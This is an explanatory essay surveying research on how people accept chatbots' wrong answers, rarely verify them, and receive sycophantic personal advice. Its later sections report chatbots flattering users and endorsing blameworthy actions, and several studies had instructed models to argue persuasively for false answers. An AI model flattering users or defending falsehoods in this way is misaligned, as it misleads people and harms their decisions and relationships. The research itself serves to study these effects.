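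In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) had 1,372 people solve short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on puzzles alone. Another 238 had ChatGPT next to each puzzle and could use it as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short justification. Participants opened the chat for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of the right answers and 79.8 percent of the wrong ones.

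The 79.8 percent overstates the harm, because the planted answer was the one people tend to think of anyway. People working alone solved only 45.8 percent of the puzzles, so some of those who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. Comparing the groups avoids this problem. People with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent of the puzzles when it was right, about 25 percentage points more than people working alone, and 31.5 percent when it was wrong, about 14 points fewer. The averages for people with the chatbot include puzzles for which they never opened the chat.

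The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those working alone, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

### Hurry, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They were no more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers than people with unlimited time (72.3 percent compared with 74.6 percent). The time limit mattered more for people who rejected a wrong answer, because fewer of them had time to find the right one.

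The chatbot was very useful to hurried people when it was right. Those who consulted it at least twice solved 71.3 percent of the puzzles on which it was right, while people with unlimited time and no chatbot solved 46.9 percent. When it was wrong, the hurried users solved only 12.1 percent.

The third experiment tested whether people could do better with a reason to be careful. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent for the participants without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2 percent compared with 87.6 percent. So they had become better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, not simply more sceptical of it. A general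 warning to distrust chatbots might not achieve this.

Even so, they followed more than half of the wrong answers. They solved 45.5 percent of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, but 64.2 percent of those they did without it. Shaw and Nave introduced the pay and the feedback together, so the experiment does not show which helped. The feedback may also have taught people that the puzzles contained traps, rather than teaching them about chatbots.

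### People with no answer of their own

A careful person can solve the bat-and-ball puzzle without help, but Dana could not have worked out her deadline by thinking harder. Her realistic alternative to accepting the chatbot's date was to admit that she did not know it.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always reply "I don't know", and the researchers measured how often they did. Some could also consult an LLM that the researchers had chosen because it got nearly all of these questions wrong.

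In the second experiment, people without the LLM declined to answer 44 percent of the questions, and people with it declined 3 percent. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, the share of right answers fell from 27.5 percent without the LLM to 9.2 percent with it. Some people must therefore have accepted the LLM's wrong answer when they had the right one or could have reached it. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with the LLM.

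In the last experiment, the LLM's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as an AI search summary does. The effect was just as strong. Without the LLM's answer, 35 percent of replies were "I don't know", compared with 1 percent with it.

Financial incentives helped only a little. When a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and "I don't know" cost nothing, people who saw the LLM's answer still said "I don't know" to only 7 percent of the questions. They got 14 percent right and 79 percent wrong, so they lost about 6.5 cents per question on average, though they could have avoided any loss by saying "I don't know" every time. People who saw no LLM answer lost less than one cent per question.

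These questions were trivia, and a few cents were at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues also point out that they did not test whether people are as willing to stop answering "I don't know" when the AI is usually right.

### An adviser that is wrong every time

People who use the same chatbot repeatedly might learn how much to rely on it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* The third experiment had the most informative design.

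In that experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, choosing between two answers and rating their confidence. One question asked whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its ten-day size on day five or day nine. Each student then revisited five of the questions with an "adviser". About half the students discussed each question with an LLM for up to five minutes. The researchers had told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to say false things. The other students saw only a one-line hint naming an answer.

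On the first four questions, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, depending on the student. Some students saw the correct answer after each question and others never did. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average, and the adviser always argued for the false answer. The table shows how many students who talked with the LLM switched to that false answer.

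| | Adviser right on the first four questions | Adviser wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students who did not | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students relied far more on an adviser that had been right than on one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference, even after four wrong answers in a row. The gap between 38 and 48 percent could easily be due to chance.

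The reliable adviser was wrong on the fifth question, yet 67 percent of the students who had seen it prove right four times gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Feedback therefore protected people from a bad adviser but not from a good adviser's occasional mistakes. Users of today's chatbots, which are right about most things, probably face the second problem more often.

People are easier to persuade when they are unsure. In the first two experiments, students had little confidence on the final question, and the adviser argued for the true answer about half the time. Without feedback, an adviser that had always been right persuaded 90 percent of students, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 89 percent. With feedback, the always-wrong adviser still persuaded 61 percent. Whether it argued for a true or a false answer made no significant difference.

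In the second experiment, where students received no feedback, they judged that the always-wrong adviser made more mistakes than the always-right one, yet followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have been sure enough to keep their own answer to a particular question but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

### Compared with human advisers

In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online were advised by either GPT-5 or another participant, and the researchers gave both kinds of adviser the same instructions to persuade. Everyone received feedback. Across all the questions, people ended up agreeing with their adviser 83 percent of the time when it was GPT-5 and 65 percent of the time when it was human.

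When the LLM disagreed with someone on the first question, before it had any track record, it persuaded them 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for human advisers. A good record also increased the LLM's persuasiveness more than it did human advisers'. On the final question, an LLM that had been right four times out of four persuaded 90 percent of people, compared with 55 percent for one that had been right twice. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent, which were not clearly different.

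Human advisers may have been less persuasive when they were right because they explained their answers badly. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the LLM's. Even when arguing for the true answer, they made a false statement in 35 percent of conversations, compared with 5 percent for the LLM. One human adviser told a partner that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

These advisers were strangers arguing for positions the researchers had assigned them, often on subjects they knew little about. The experiment shows that an LLM persuades better than an amateur debater, but not that people would believe a chatbot over a welfare adviser or a doctor.

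### Why everyday questions rarely bring feedback

Feedback made a large difference in these experiments, but everyday users often don't get it. Jones and colleagues give several reasons. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they have trouble noticing mistakes. The results of advice about diet, money or a career may take months or years to appear. They may also have many causes, so a rejected job application does not show that the chatbot's advice on it was poor. Some questions, such as whether it was right to confront a relative, never get a definite answer.

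Dana does get unusually clear feedback when the office tells her that her appeal is late, but it comes six weeks after the question, too late to help.

People tend to get the quickest feedback on low-stakes questions. Someone who asks how to remove a wine stain or reset a router finds out within the hour whether the advice worked. If chatbots do well on such questions, users see a record of success like the one that made the reliable adviser so persuasive.

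### What an explanation adds

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, which might help people catch mistakes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, where 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's replies in advance, varying whether they were correct, included an explanation, or included links to sources.

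Explanations made people more likely to rely on Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Both explanations and sources made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

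An LLM can write a plausible explanation for almost any answer, so an explanation is weak evidence that the answer is right. On the final question of Jones and colleagues' third experiment, where the adviser was always wrong, 17 percent of the students who saw only a one-line hint switched to the false answer, compared with 42 percent of those who had a conversation. The conversations were longer and more fluent than the hints as well as full of arguments, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference was due to the arguments.

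Some false answers are hard for an LLM to defend at length. When the LLM had to argue that the sourdough starter reaches half its size on day five, it abandoned the claim in 54 percent of conversations. A wrong deadline is easier to defend, and Dana's chatbot calculated the end date correctly from the wrong time limit, which may have made the answer look more carefully researched than it was.

### Choosing a car

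Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, studied a more ordinary decision. They asked 90 people in the United States to imagine buying vehicles for a delivery service they ran. For each of five pairs of SUVs, participants had to choose the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine and others an LLM-based search tool.

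On the first four pairs, the two groups chose correctly about equally often, 92 percent of the time with the search engine and 95 percent with the LLM tool. The LLM users took about half as long, 1.6 minutes per decision compared with 3.4. The fifth pair included a Toyota 4Runner, chosen because the LLM tool tended to report its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that pair, 93 percent of the search engine users chose correctly, compared with 47 percent of the LLM users.

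Of the 51 people with the LLM tool, the 27 who received wrong information all chose the wrong vehicle, and the 24 who received correct information all chose the right one. Nobody who got a wrong answer rephrased the question or asked about the vehicles separately. Whether people got a wrong answer depended partly on their wording. Most of those misled by a single query had pasted in the researchers' question verbatim, while those who used their own words tended to get the right figures.

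Afterwards, the LLM users and the search engine users rated their results as equally reliable, but the LLM users enjoyed the experience much more. They had no reason to suspect the cargo figure, because nothing about the number showed that it was for the wrong seat position.

The experiment used GPT-3.5 in spring 2023. That model is long out of date, and unlike most current search tools, the tool did not show links to its sources. A current model would be much less likely to get the 4Runner wrong, but it is unclear whether people would be more likely to notice if it did.

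### Who is easiest to mislead

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, trust in AI was the factor most strongly linked to following wrong answers. When the chatbot was wrong, someone one standard deviation above average in trust had about four times the odds of following it, rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle, as someone with average trust. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the chatbot.

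People who did well on a short reasoning test were harder to mislead, as were people who enjoy thinking hard. Jones and colleagues also found that students who enjoy thinking hard were harder to persuade. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability answered more questions on those subjects correctly, but they were no better at resisting the adviser. Few of them claimed advanced knowledge, so the result may not apply to experts.

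Confidence only partly protected students from accepting wrong answers. Those who were sure of a correct answer were harder to talk out of it, but 45 percent of the answers students gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. A student who trusted their own certainty would therefore have rejected a good deal of correct advice.

### Planted errors and real ones

These percentages are not estimates of how often people accept wrong answers at home. The participants were mostly American students or people paid small amounts to take part in online studies. A wrong answer cost them a few cents or nothing, so they had less reason to be careful than someone with a real problem.

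Planted errors are also more frequent than real ones. The chatbot was wrong about half of the time in Shaw and Nave's puzzles and nearly always in the film questions. Participants had probably learned from everyday use that chatbots are usually right, and they had little chance to adjust after a few minutes of contrary evidence, often with no feedback. However, the researchers picked believable errors, whereas some real errors are absurd enough to notice.

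Telling a model to persuade probably exaggerates its influence on people who defend their own view. An ordinary chatbot often backs down when a user challenges it, but the LLM in Jones and colleagues' experiments rarely did. This difference matters less for someone like Dana, who had no date in mind and so no basis for challenging the chatbot.

### When following the chatbot is reasonable

Accepting a wrong answer can be reasonable, since anyone who relies on a good source will sometimes be misled by it. Marcoccia and colleagues say that following AI advice is usually rational, which is why they chose questions that the LLM would get wrong. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice.

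AI advice can also correct errors that people make on their own. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States on common biases, such as sticking with a bad choice because of the money already spent on it. AI advice could reduce these biases, though the effect depended on the bias and on how the advice was designed.

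Shaw and Nave's figures make it possible to calculate how accurate a chatbot must be for consulting it to pay. A right answer raised the chance of solving a puzzle by 25.2 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 14.3. If *p* is the share of the chatbot's answers that are right, then:

Average change in accuracy = *p* × 25.2 − (1 − *p*) × 14.3

This is above zero when *p* is more than 14.3/39.5, or about 36 percent. The paper's abstract rounds the two effects to 25 and 15 points, which gives a threshold of 37.5 percent. Even a chatbot that was wrong more often than right could therefore have raised accuracy on these puzzles. One that was right 90 percent of the time would raise it by about 21 points.

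The threshold is so low because people working alone solved only 46 percent of the puzzles, and because people using the chatbot rejected some of its wrong answers. If they had followed every answer, their accuracy would have matched the chatbot's, so the threshold would have been the 46 percent that people reached alone.

In the car task, people with an ordinary search engine chose correctly 93 percent of the time, and the LLM users followed every answer they got on the last pair. The LLM would therefore have to be right about 93 percent of the time to match search. A tool that was right 90 percent of the time would have raised puzzle scores considerably and slightly lowered the quality of car choices, while saving people nearly two minutes per decision. Someone buying a single car would probably prefer to spend the extra two minutes for a better chance of choosing correctly.

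### What the average hides

The break-even calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a chatbot is right on 90 of 100 questions and its effects are the same as in the puzzles, its right answers lead to about 22.7 additional right decisions and its wrong answers spoil about 1.4. The benefit far outweighs the harm if every decision matters equally. But if each spoiled decision does about 16 times as much harm as an additional right decision does good, the gains and losses cancel out.

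At 99 percent accuracy, the spoiled decisions would have to be about 175 times as harmful. Losing months of rent support easily matters that much more than picking a slightly better film. One wrong answer could therefore leave a person worse off over the year, even if the chatbot helped with nearly every other question.

Chatbots may also be less accurate on these questions, because many deadlines and local rules are rare facts that follow no pattern, and models tend to get such facts wrong. A chatbot that is right 95 percent of the time overall could be right only 60 percent of the time about appeals for a particular benefit, and its users could not tell this from their own experience.

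How accurate a chatbot must be to help Dana depends on what she would use instead. No chatbot could have improved on reading her letter, but one that was right even half the time would have been a better source than her neighbour.

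## Whether people check what they are told

In most of the experiments on accepting wrong answers, people could consult only the chatbot. At home, Dana could have opened another tab, phoned the benefits office or taken the letter out of the drawer. Researchers have started to measure how often people take such steps, using saved conversations, screen recordings and counts of clicks on sources.

### Questions and objections in real conversations

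*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) classified 489,283 exchanges (a chatbot's answer plus the user's next message) from two collections of real conversations. ShareChat holds conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that people shared publicly. WildChat holds ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to their release.

In 368,644 exchanges, the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's reply engaged with it. In 28.7 percent of them, the user questioned the answer by asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?", or disputed it by saying it was wrong or offering a correction. In the other 71.3 percent, users carried on as if the answer were right.

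This rate measures how often people question an answer in the chat, not how often they verify it. Someone who typed "Are you sure?" and accepted the reply counts as having questioned the answer, while someone who confirmed it on the official page without saying so counts as having accepted it. The logs also don't record whether a person later asked a doctor or a friend. The data exclude answers that nobody replied to, so Dana's conversation would not have counted, because she asked one question, read the reply and closed the chat.

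Users also chose which conversations to share, and they may be more likely to share one in which they caught the chatbot making a mistake, which would raise the rate of disputes. Users questioned or disputed 30.3 percent of answers in ShareChat and 25.2 percent in WildChat. The difference fits that explanation, but the two collections also differ in their users and chatbots.

An LLM assigned the labels, and one person reviewed a sample without seeing the labels. The reviewer agreed with 89 percent of the "questioning" labels, 92 percent of the "disputing" labels and 81 percent of the "accepting" labels. Some of the messages that the LLM labeled "accepting" and the reviewer did not may have been questions or objections, in which case 28.7 percent is too low. Biswas and Lin did not measure how many such messages the LLM missed, and no second person checked the reviewer's judgments.

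Questions and objections were concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned or disputed more than 70 percent of the answers. These conversations were most common in technical help and least common in writing tasks. A person whose code fails to run has an obvious reason to object, whereas Dana's wrong date caused no trouble for six weeks.

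The answers gave users little to check. About 31.9 percent appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33 percent contained a web address. A phrase such as "according to official guidance" makes an answer sound better founded without making it easier to check. Both figures are rough. The software that looked for appeals to authority was right about 67 percent of the time in a test of some 20 examples, and correcting for that would reduce the 31.9 percent to about 21 percent. The saved records may also omit links that users saw on screen, so 1.33 percent is probably too low.

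### When a check is worth the effort

Checking takes time, and nobody could check everything a chatbot writes. Biswas and Lin draw on research that treats the search for evidence as a choice weighed against time and effort. In its simplest form, a check pays when:

Believed chance of error × cost of the error > effort of checking

Suppose Dana would lose $1,500 in rent support by missing her deadline, and she values her time at $18 an hour. Dividing the effort by $1,500 gives the believed chance of error above which each check pays:

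| Way of checking | Time | Effort | Pays if the believed chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the letter in the drawer | 10 minutes | $3 | 0.2% |
| Find the official web page | 20 minutes | $6 | 0.4% |
| Phone the office and wait on hold | 2 hours | $36 | 2.4% |
| Visit a welfare adviser | 5 hours | $90 | 6% |

If the true chance that the chatbot's date is too late is 10 percent, Dana's expected loss is $150, and any one of these checks is worth making. If she believes the chance is 1 percent, she puts the expected loss at $15, so she would read the letter or find the web page but would not phone or visit anyone. If she believes it is 0.1 percent, she puts the loss at $1.50, and even opening the drawer seems a waste of time. In both cases, her expected loss without a check is still $150, because it depends on the true chance.

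Dana probably made no such calculation. If it never occurs to her that the answer could be wrong, she is in effect treating the chance of error as zero, and no check seems worthwhile, however much she stands to lose. The chatbot's success with her other questions also lowers her estimate of that chance.

The formula applies only if the check would reveal the error. If a web search would lead Dana to the right page only half the time, the search's expected benefit halves, and the threshold for searching rises from 0.4 to 0.8 percent.

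For many everyday questions, not checking is the right choice. If advice about a wine stain has a 10 percent chance of being wrong and a mistake would cost $5, a check is worth 50 cents, or about 100 seconds of Dana's time. The 28.7 percent rate therefore can't show whether people check too little, because that depends on whether they check the answers where a mistake would be expensive.

### What careful users did differently

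Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded people's behaviour while they worked with a chatbot that gave them false information. The 77 participants, recruited from two universities, had a chatbot and a search engine open beside each task and 15 minutes to finish it. Each task called for a different kind of check:

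- In a quiz, participants ranked 15 items by their importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking, which people could test against common sense.
- In a summary of a 700-word scientific article, the chatbot changed 11 details. For example, it wrote that sneezing flushes out cells, when the article said particulates. People could find these errors by reading the article.
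- In a plan for a trip to Copenhagen, the chatbot made 20 false statements, such as wrong admission prices or places that are not in the city. People could find these only by looking elsewhere.

In the summary and trip-planning tasks, the researchers measured overreliance by how many planted errors remained in the finished work. In the quiz, they measured it by how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it. They then used software to group short stretches of clicking, scrolling and typing, and looked for patterns that went with high or low overreliance.

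Careful users tended to read the task before turning to the chatbot. In the trip task, they pasted text one to three times a minute and sometimes edited it afterwards, while heavy reliers pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and didn't edit the text. In the quiz, careful users read the chatbot's ranking and then worked through the items themselves. Heavy reliers went back to it for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds.

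In the fifth pattern, nine quiz participants had doubts, paused for a long time and then wrote to the chatbot. This behaviour never appeared among the groups with low overreliance. The researchers had told the chatbot to defend its ranking, so when participants asked questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?", it gave a plausible justification. One participant who had disagreed with the ranking reported that "it convinced me". Unlike Dana, these people were skeptical, but they took their doubts to the chatbot that had made the error, even though they had a search engine open beside it.

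The patterns come from small groups, and the researchers had to infer what people were thinking from their mouse and keyboard activity. The time limit may also have forced some people to paste without reading. Careful people may be more inclined to read the task first, so the study does not show that reading it first makes people careful.

### People who always check and people who never do

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested what makes people consult sources other than a chatbot. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could open a Google search with a button next to the chatbot or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

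Eighty-two people visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Only 54, about a quarter, checked some answers this way and not others, which is what the formula recommends when questions differ in risk. When the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked under certain conditions. Some of them may have checked with another AI tool instead of a website, but people also seem to describe themselves as more selective than they are.

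Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people visited a website. Trust in chatbots mattered most, and people with more of it were much less likely to visit one. They reported their trust after the quiz, so checking may have affected it. People were also more likely to visit a website if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, and so more likely to be answered wrongly.

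The researchers also gave half the participants a neutral chatbot and half a warm one that began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth did not change how often people checked answers, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with a wrong one. Yazan and colleagues stress this effect, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large and only just missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people agree more whether or not the chatbot is right.

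Visiting more websites did not make people more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so a search could easily support the wrong answer. One question was which country has the most forest per person. The chatbot's answer was French Guiana, which has the most but is a French territory rather than a country. The right answer at the time was Suriname. Someone who checked "French Guiana" could find a page that appeared to confirm it.

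People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted them more than usual. This suggests that the higher accuracy came from the kind of people who compare tools, not from the comparison itself. People who knew more about AI checked no more often than others, yet they were more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

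Many people dropped out when the researchers asked them to install the extension. Those who stayed knew it was tracking them and had a search button on every page, so they probably checked more than people do at home.

### Clicks on the sources

Links make AI search summaries easier to check, but few people click them. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked a source in the summary on 1 percent of their visits to search pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary. They also ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

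Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found that the gaps remained after they adjusted for the type of search and for differences between users. The type of search might explain part of the gap because summaries appear more often for some searches than others. In Pew's data, 60 percent of searches that began with a question word such as "what" or "when" produced a summary, compared with 18 percent of all searches. The 1 percent figure may be slightly low because the researchers tracked only the first three sources in each summary.

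An experiment with 1,065 US users in early 2026 provides stronger evidence that the summaries themselves reduce clicks. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had people install a browser extension that hid the summaries for some of them without leaving a visible gap. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose summaries were hidden. With the summary, 72 percent of these searches led to no outside click, compared with 54 percent without it. A later version of the analysis, presented by Agarwal (2026), gives nearly the same effects. Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the summaries received only about 8 percent of all clicks.

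People often click an ordinary search result to get an answer in the first place, and a summary removes that need, so not all of the drop in clicks is a drop in checking. Clicks on the summary's own sources measure checking better, though readers can also compare the summary with the text of the results below it. Many searches also have little at stake. However, someone who clicks an ordinary result at least sees the page the information comes from, where a heading might show that it concerns a different benefit.

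People also seldom follow links from ChatGPT to other websites. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) examined desktop browsing in US households from October 2024 to July 2025. People followed a link to an outside website in 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 percent of Google searches. In 74.4 percent of the households that used ChatGPT, nobody followed such a link in the ten months. Many sessions needed no source, such as those in which people wanted help with a letter, and during much of this period ChatGPT did not search the web for every user. Shi and colleagues also could not count people who left the chat and typed in a website's address.

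### Asking the chatbot whether it is sure

Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" is the easiest check, but it rarely separates right answers from wrong ones. The reply comes from the same model, and Liu and colleagues note that models sometimes abandon correct answers when users challenge them and sometimes stick to wrong ones.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions like Dana's and gets 80 right. When users ask whether it is sure, it withdraws a quarter of its right answers and half of its wrong ones:

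| | Right at first | Wrong at first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot withdraws the answer | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Chatbot stands by the answer | 60 | 10 | 70 |

Two thirds of the answers the chatbot withdraws were right. Of those it stands by, 10 in 70 are wrong, so its assurance reduces the chance of error only from 20 to about 14 percent. If Dana took that assurance as proof, she would see even less reason to open the drawer. Asking the question would then have made her more likely to miss her deadline than if she had kept her doubts.

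Asking the same question in a new conversation is somewhat better, because if the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong. But the model may make the same mistake twice, so matching answers are only weak evidence that it is right.

A more useful follow-up is "Where does it say that?", provided the person then opens whatever the chatbot names.

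## Personal advice and the chatbot's tendency to agree

Asking "Where does it say that?" works for a deadline because a letter or web page states the date. Suppose that Dana's sister had offered to handle the appeal and Dana had refused. After the missed deadline, her sister tells Dana it was her own fault, and they stop speaking. Dana asks the chatbot whether she should be the one to apologise. No document contains the answer, sensible friends could disagree about it, and Dana may never learn whether she chose well.

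The chatbot also has only Dana's account. She may not mention that her sister had already spent an evening sorting the bank statements, perhaps because it doesn't occur to her or because it makes her look worse. A friend who knows both sisters could bring it up, but a chatbot can only ask about the other side or point out that it is missing. If it tells Dana she did nothing wrong, its reply may contain no false statement, so a test of factual accuracy would find no error.

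### How training rewards agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Part of it comes from post-training, in which companies ask people to compare replies to the same message, then adjust the model to produce the kind they prefer. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) traces sycophancy to this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, because raters prefer replies that match their own views.

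A slight preference for agreement among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. If raters choose the more agreeable of two replies 55 times out of 100, the model may learn to agree nearly every time, because training favours whichever reply is more likely to be chosen.

Users also push for agreement during the conversation. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026, found using software, in which people asked the company's chatbot, Claude, what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of the conversations in which the user objected to something it had written, and in 9 percent of the others. People objected most often in conversations about relationships. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it hard for the model to stay neutral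 when it has only one side of a story and the user is pressing for support.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used three collections of messages:

- For 3,027 general requests for advice, people's replies endorsed the action 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher on average.
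- For 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who was wrong in a conflict, the researchers kept only posts whose writers the readers had blamed. The models still sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.
- For 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47 percent of the time.

In one of the Reddit cases, described by the technology news site The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The top human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that the person's intention to clean up was "commendable" and that the lack of bins was unfortunate.

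The headline result, that AI endorsed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is easy to misread because the figure appears to be the average of three percentage-point gaps (48, 51 and 47). A relative increase cannot be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero. On general advice, the models endorsed the user about 87 percent of the time, more than twice as often as people did. The endorsement rate excludes replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the action, so for a typical model only 885 of the 3,027 replies to general questions counted.

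The zero for the Reddit posts reflects how the researchers chose them, and Reddit users may be unusually harsh judges. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that arguing is the norm there. However, Cheng and colleagues report similar results when paid online workers judged the posts instead. Maier and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having people discuss a decision in a live chat with either ChatGPT or another participant. ChatGPT affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers.

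Anthropic's own figures are much lower than those from Cheng and colleagues. Its software found sycophancy in 9 percent of the conversations seeking guidance, though the share rose to 25 percent for relationships and 38 percent for spirituality. Relationships made up 12 percent of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. The gap is partly due to different definitions. Anthropic's software checked for behavior such as excessive praise and giving way under pressure, while Cheng and colleagues counted every endorsement, including deserved ones. Also, most people who ask Claude for guidance have presumably done nothing wrong, whereas the Reddit writers had all been blamed. Finally, another Claude model did Anthropic's grading and may have been lenient.

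### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict described on Reddit, where readers had blamed the person who posted it, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot set up to either endorse or criticise their conduct. The endorsing chatbot agreed about as often as commercial ones do. Afterwards, all participants rated, on seven-point scales, how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

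| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, endorsed v criticised | Willingness to repair, endorsed v criticised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, where willingness to repair fell by about half a point out of seven. Dana would also know far more about her own quarrel than the chatbot. But the effect extended to what participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had read criticism, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an endorsement.

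Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted their source more, and were about 13 percent more likely to say they would return to it. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not weaken its effect on their judgment. Companies train their chatbots on this kind of approval, which is why Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will solve the problem.

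A preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) included only two of the experiments, with 1,604 people, and found that chatbots endorsed users' actions 50 percent more than people did. The published version added the test of human and AI labels and reached the same conclusions.

The main weakness of these experiments is that nobody got a neutral reply, so the difference between the groups may come as much from criticism making people doubt themselves as from agreement making them surer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot. In a test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with an agreeing chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one.

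Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. If they are right, a balanced answer might leave Dana nearly as sure of herself as a flattering one, and she might reconsider only if the chatbot openly disagreed. Open disagreement was rare in the live chats run by Maier and colleagues. Human advisers openly challenged the other person in 3 percent of conversations, and ChatGPT never did.

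### Whether people act on the advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked people what they had done after getting advice, rather than measuring intentions such as willingness to apologise. They recruited 2,302 adults, chosen to resemble the UK population, and randomly assigned most of them to discuss their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. A control group talked with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a personal problem reported following the advice.

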